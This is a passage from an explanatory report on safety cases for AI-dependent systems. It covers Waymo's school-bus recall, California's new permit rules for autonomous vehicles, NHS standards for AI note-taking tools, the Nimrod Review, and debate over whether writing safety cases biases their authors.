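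This is evidence about the process and only weakly supports conclusions about the cars. Favarò and colleagues themselves say that the quality of the argument does not necessarily reflect the quality of the driving system.

That same autumn, Waymo cars were failing to stop for school buses, a well-known hazard. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including one on 1 December, according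 to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

In early December Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, carried out through a software update. It declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. Two more incidents occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating these and the earlier incidents.

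Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). A car that repeatedly breaks a rule meant to protect children has a fault even if he is right about the overall rate. Favarò and colleagues warn that overall rates can hide poor performance in a single situation, so their method includes criteria for single events.

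In the four-claim structure used for the grid battery, this was a failure of compliance. The hazard was already known, since it appears in traffic law. A narrower operating domain that kept the cars away from schools when buses were loading could also have removed the hazard, at some cost in lost fares.

The NTSB cannot order a company to do anything. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that the board's work is still valuable because companies' responses to its recommendations let others judge how seriously the industry takes them. He adds that the board can investigate incidents in which nobody was hurt.

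### California's permit

On 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised rules that require a safety case for a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with federal practice, in which manufacturers may publish a self-assessment that NHTSA does not approve or comment on. Most of these self-assessments have been general descriptions of the product. The DMV will examine the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts.

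The text of the deployment rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, names five subjects for the safety case:

- functional safety, or what happens when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, or what can go wrong when nothing has failed
- AI safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The manufacturer must also address 14 more detailed areas, or explain why one does not apply. It must define the operating domain, certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it, and describe how the vehicle reacts when conditions change. Emergency officials can also change the domain's boundary during operation by sending a message that closes an area. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

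California's DMV will not necessarily see the full evidence behind a manufacturer's safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the evidence may be too technical and long, so a manufacturer need only describe how it supports the case, though the department can ask for more. The DMV also declined to prescribe one standard because no single standard covers automated driving. UL 4600, a widely cited American standard for safety cases, lists topics to consider but leaves the form of the argument open.

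A manufacturer of driverless cars must complete at least 100,000 test miles before commercial service, half of them with a test driver on board. For heavy trucks, the minimum is a million miles. By the formula given earlier, 100,000 miles without a given kind of crash would show with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 33,000 miles. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show by testing alone that its cars cause deaths less often than this. The required miles can expose ordinary faults, but the safety case needs other evidence to support its claim about deaths.

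The DMV also changed what companies report from those tests. Companies used to report every time the self-driving mode switched off, including when a test driver took over just in case. The DMV concluded that these counts gave no meaningful insight into safety, so companies now report takeovers in response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably.

To approve a permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Covington points out that the rules do not define this phrase, so officials have wide discretion.

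### Rules elsewhere

European and United Nations rules for automated driving use the same idea of unreasonable risk but take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). The EU rule also compares the system with human driving in the same operating domain. Motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so an average that includes motorway driving is the wrong standard for a taxi that stays on city streets. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher baseline, a "careful and competent" human driver. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

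Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the SELF DRIVE Act, a US bill, would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators. Smart Cities Dive reported that a draft a House committee discussed in January 2026 would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. States could not regulate a vehicle whose safety case was on file with NHTSA, although they might still regulate vehicles already in use. In 2021, Waymo had proposed self-certification as a first step.

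If Congress passed that version, a company could file its own certificate and avoid much of California's review. A House subcommittee forwarded the bill in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11, according to Congress Docket (2026). In June, vehicle safety provisions in a wider transport bill were still at the committee stage, according to Holland & Knight (2026). California's Teamsters union has promised legal action against the state's rules, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

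In Britain, the authorities that enforce safety law for industrial plants, railways and other safety-related systems expect engineers to show that a system is safe. For established technology, engineers usually do this by following recognised standards. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), an Institution of Engineering and Technology guide written by a group that included former nuclear and workplace safety inspectors, says that no generally agreed norms exist yet for AI. Engineers therefore have to argue from first principles and be more cautious where the consequences could be severe. The guide warns that following its advice may not be enough to comply fully with the law.

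### Software that writes medical notes

The National Health Service in England requires safety cases for much of its software. The standard DCB0129 applies to the supplier, and the standard DCB0160 applies to the hospital or surgery that uses the product. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each also keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report.

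NHS England guidance from April 2025 applied both standards to AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The task is fairly narrow because the software only produces a note, which the doctor can compare with what the patient said.

One hazard in the log might be that the draft omits a penicillin allergy and another doctor later prescribes penicillin. The usual safeguard is that the doctor reads and approves every note. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool omits an allergy in 1 of every 2,000 consultations and doctors notice 80% of the omissions. One approved note in 10,000 would then omit an allergy, which is five a year at a large surgery with 50,000 annual consultations.

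The hospital needs its own safety case because the supplier can measure how often its tool omits an allergy, but not how carefully a tired doctor reads the 30th note of the day. The hospital could test the doctors' review by planting errors in drafts during training sessions and counting how many the doctors correct.

Neither standard requires a central regulator to approve the safety case before use. The hospital reads the supplier's report and decides whether to use the product. The standards also work only if people follow them, and in June 2025 NHS England warned that health services were using note-taking tools that did not meet its requirements.

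### Who does the work, and what it costs

| Setting | Who writes the case | Who reviews it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's internal process | Safety experts in the company | Owners of the test methods and another internal reviewer | The company |
| California permit | The manufacturer | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | The DMV |
| NHS software | The supplier and the hospital each write one | A clinical safety officer in each organisation | The hospital |

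Only the California arrangement gives an outside reviewer the power to refuse an application, and it is also the slowest. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete and another 30 to list its deficiencies, so a company may wait 12 weeks for comments on the content. For a driverless vehicle, 30 days must also pass between a public notice and approval.

The application fee is $3,275. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the fee would pay for about 33 hours of a reviewer's time, or a little over two hours for each of the 14 areas. The department may have other money for the work, but a thorough review of a large safety case would take far longer than 33 hours.

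Testing costs the company much more. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 50,000 miles with a test driver take 2,500 hours. A truck company has to drive 500,000 miles with a driver on board, which takes 10,000 hours at 50 miles an hour, or five to six years of work for one full-time driver. The driverless miles take additional time.

Few figures have been published on the cost of writing a safety case. The work requires knowledge of hazard analysis, the AI system, its tests, computer security and the daily operation of the service, and few people know all five. A small utility would probably have to hire some of these experts. If the safety case for its battery took £100,000 of staff and consultants' time, that might be hard to justify for one battery. If 100 identical batteries shared the case, it would cost £1,000 per battery, though each site would still need its own checks.

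### Changes that reopen the case

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company reassesses its readiness when it upgrades the software, introduces a new vehicle or expands into a new operating domain. Before each launch, it sets the performance the new version must reach.

California's law has a narrower list of changes for which a company with a deployment permit must apply again.

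| Change | New application? |
|---|---|
| The service starts running on Sundays | Yes |
| It expands into a new area | Yes |
| It adds a different model of car | Yes |
| Its maximum speed rises by 20 miles an hour | Yes |
| Its maximum speed rises by 10 miles an hour | No |
| The company retrains the neural network that drives the car | Not on the list |

For each listed change, the company has to pay the fee again, update its safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive at least 25,000 more test miles. Starting to run on Sundays can therefore require more paperwork than replacing the network, even though a new network could change how the car behaves everywhere. The speed rule is better designed because it applies to the total increase over the speed on the permit, so a company can't avoid review by making two increases of 10 miles an hour.

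Regulators have a practical reason to leave retraining off the list. If a company updated its software every week and had to drive 25,000 test miles before carrying passengers with each new version, it would drive 1.3 million test miles a year. But some updates matter much more than others, so a regulator could let the company release minor updates after a fixed set of tests and require a full review when an update changes the network's design or fails one of those tests.

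After an incident, the DMV can also request information, reduce the number of vehicles, shrink the operating domain, limit operating hours or require a test driver in the car again. It can immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. The DMV also says manufacturers must refine the safety case throughout the system's life.

Some changes come from a supplier. The IET's guide recommends controlling the versions of everything a safety function depends on, including training data, AI algorithms, operating systems and code from other companies. This is particularly important for a product built on someone else's general-purpose model. Suppose the note-taking tool's supplier switches to a newer model that writes more fluent notes but omits an allergy in 1 of 500 consultations. If doctors still catch 80% of the omissions, the surgery's wrong notes rise from five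 a year to 20, but its safety case still contains the old figure.

To protect itself, the hospital can use its contract to require notice of every model change, and it can refuse an update until the supplier has repeated the tests. The battery's owner could do the same.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was escaped fuel touching a very hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

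Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that proper work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

The records showed that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. The customer did not check closely enough, and the independent adviser did not do its job properly either. The three organisations relied on each other for careful review, but none of them provided it.

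Thirty years of flying was evidence, but not enough to conclude that the aircraft was safe, because engineers had modified it during that time, including adding equipment for refuelling in the air, and its parts had aged. The record from the earlier configuration was weak evidence about the new danger. The same mistake is possible with a battery whose owner changes the cells after years of use, or with a driving system whose record comes mostly from older software.

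Haddon-Cave also listed common faults in other safety cases. Many were too long and written in obscure language, and consultants often produced them with little help from the people who operated the equipment. Audits tended to examine the process rather than the substance. He wanted the armed forces to bring the work back in-house and to call the documents "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of arguing that the system was safe. He thought they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on paperwork.

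He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, and the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

His criticism of audits applies to the TÜV SÜD audit of Waymo only to the extent that the audit covered the company's procedures. Waymo's method separates the people who write the safety case from those who own the tests and requires them to write down limitations, and nobody has shown that its staff treated the case as a formality.

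A hazard specification that people can read helps with some of the faults Haddon-Cave found. If three of the four hazards in the battery's log were still open, a reviewer would see this on the first page. But the Nimrod's open hazards were also written down, so readable records protect people only if somebody has to close each entry before the system goes into service.

### Does writing a safety case bias its authors?

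Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and stop once the argument seems complete. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also criticises the usual tree diagrams, which treat each claim separately and list its evidence beneath it. Accidents often come from interactions between parts, which such diagrams can hide.

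Favarò and colleagues accept that their tables may have the same weakness as the diagrams, so they added the columns for limitations and counter-arguments. They also say that having separate people write the case helps them find reasons why a claim may fail, and that publishing the method invites criticism.

These measures probably help, but the counter-argument column only records alternatives to the authors' approach and why they rejected them. A team might explain there why it compared the car with an attentive human driver instead of an average one. That is useful, but it doesn't cover how the car might still hit a child. The authors also choose which objections to record, and the additional reviewer works for the same company.

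AI safety researchers also disagree about whether writing safety cases harms or improves judgement. Ryan Greenblatt expects it to harm researchers' judgement because they would have to argue that a model is safe, and he prefers reports that set out the risks. Joshua Clymer says that thinking about safety cases has made his own reasoning clearer and led him to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once many people use a model. He still thinks risk reports are more practical for now, partly because safety cases take more work and put a stricter barrier on development.

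Both researchers could be right, since writing a safety case can reveal some gaps while making its authors too confident about the rest. Having outsiders search for defeaters may still reveal gaps while reducing that overconfidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether engineers who write a safety case miss more hazards than engineers who write a risk report from the same evidence. Researchers could test this with planted errors, which can also be used to test auditors.

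The choice of format probably matters less for a narrow task. Whoever writes the battery's safety case has to deal with each hazard in the log, including those an outsider added, so they have less room to be selective than in an argument about everything a general-purpose model might do. Bias can still affect what the log omits and the numbers in it, such as the assumed upper limit for heat from a clogged filter.

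Greenblatt also worries about tests that would support a safety case if they went well but would change nobody's decision if they went badly. A developer can address this by writing down, before each test, which result would stop the release. Favarò and colleagues say missing a target delays approval at Waymo. To confirm that, an outsider would need to see the targets, when the company set them, and evidence of at least one launch it postponed.
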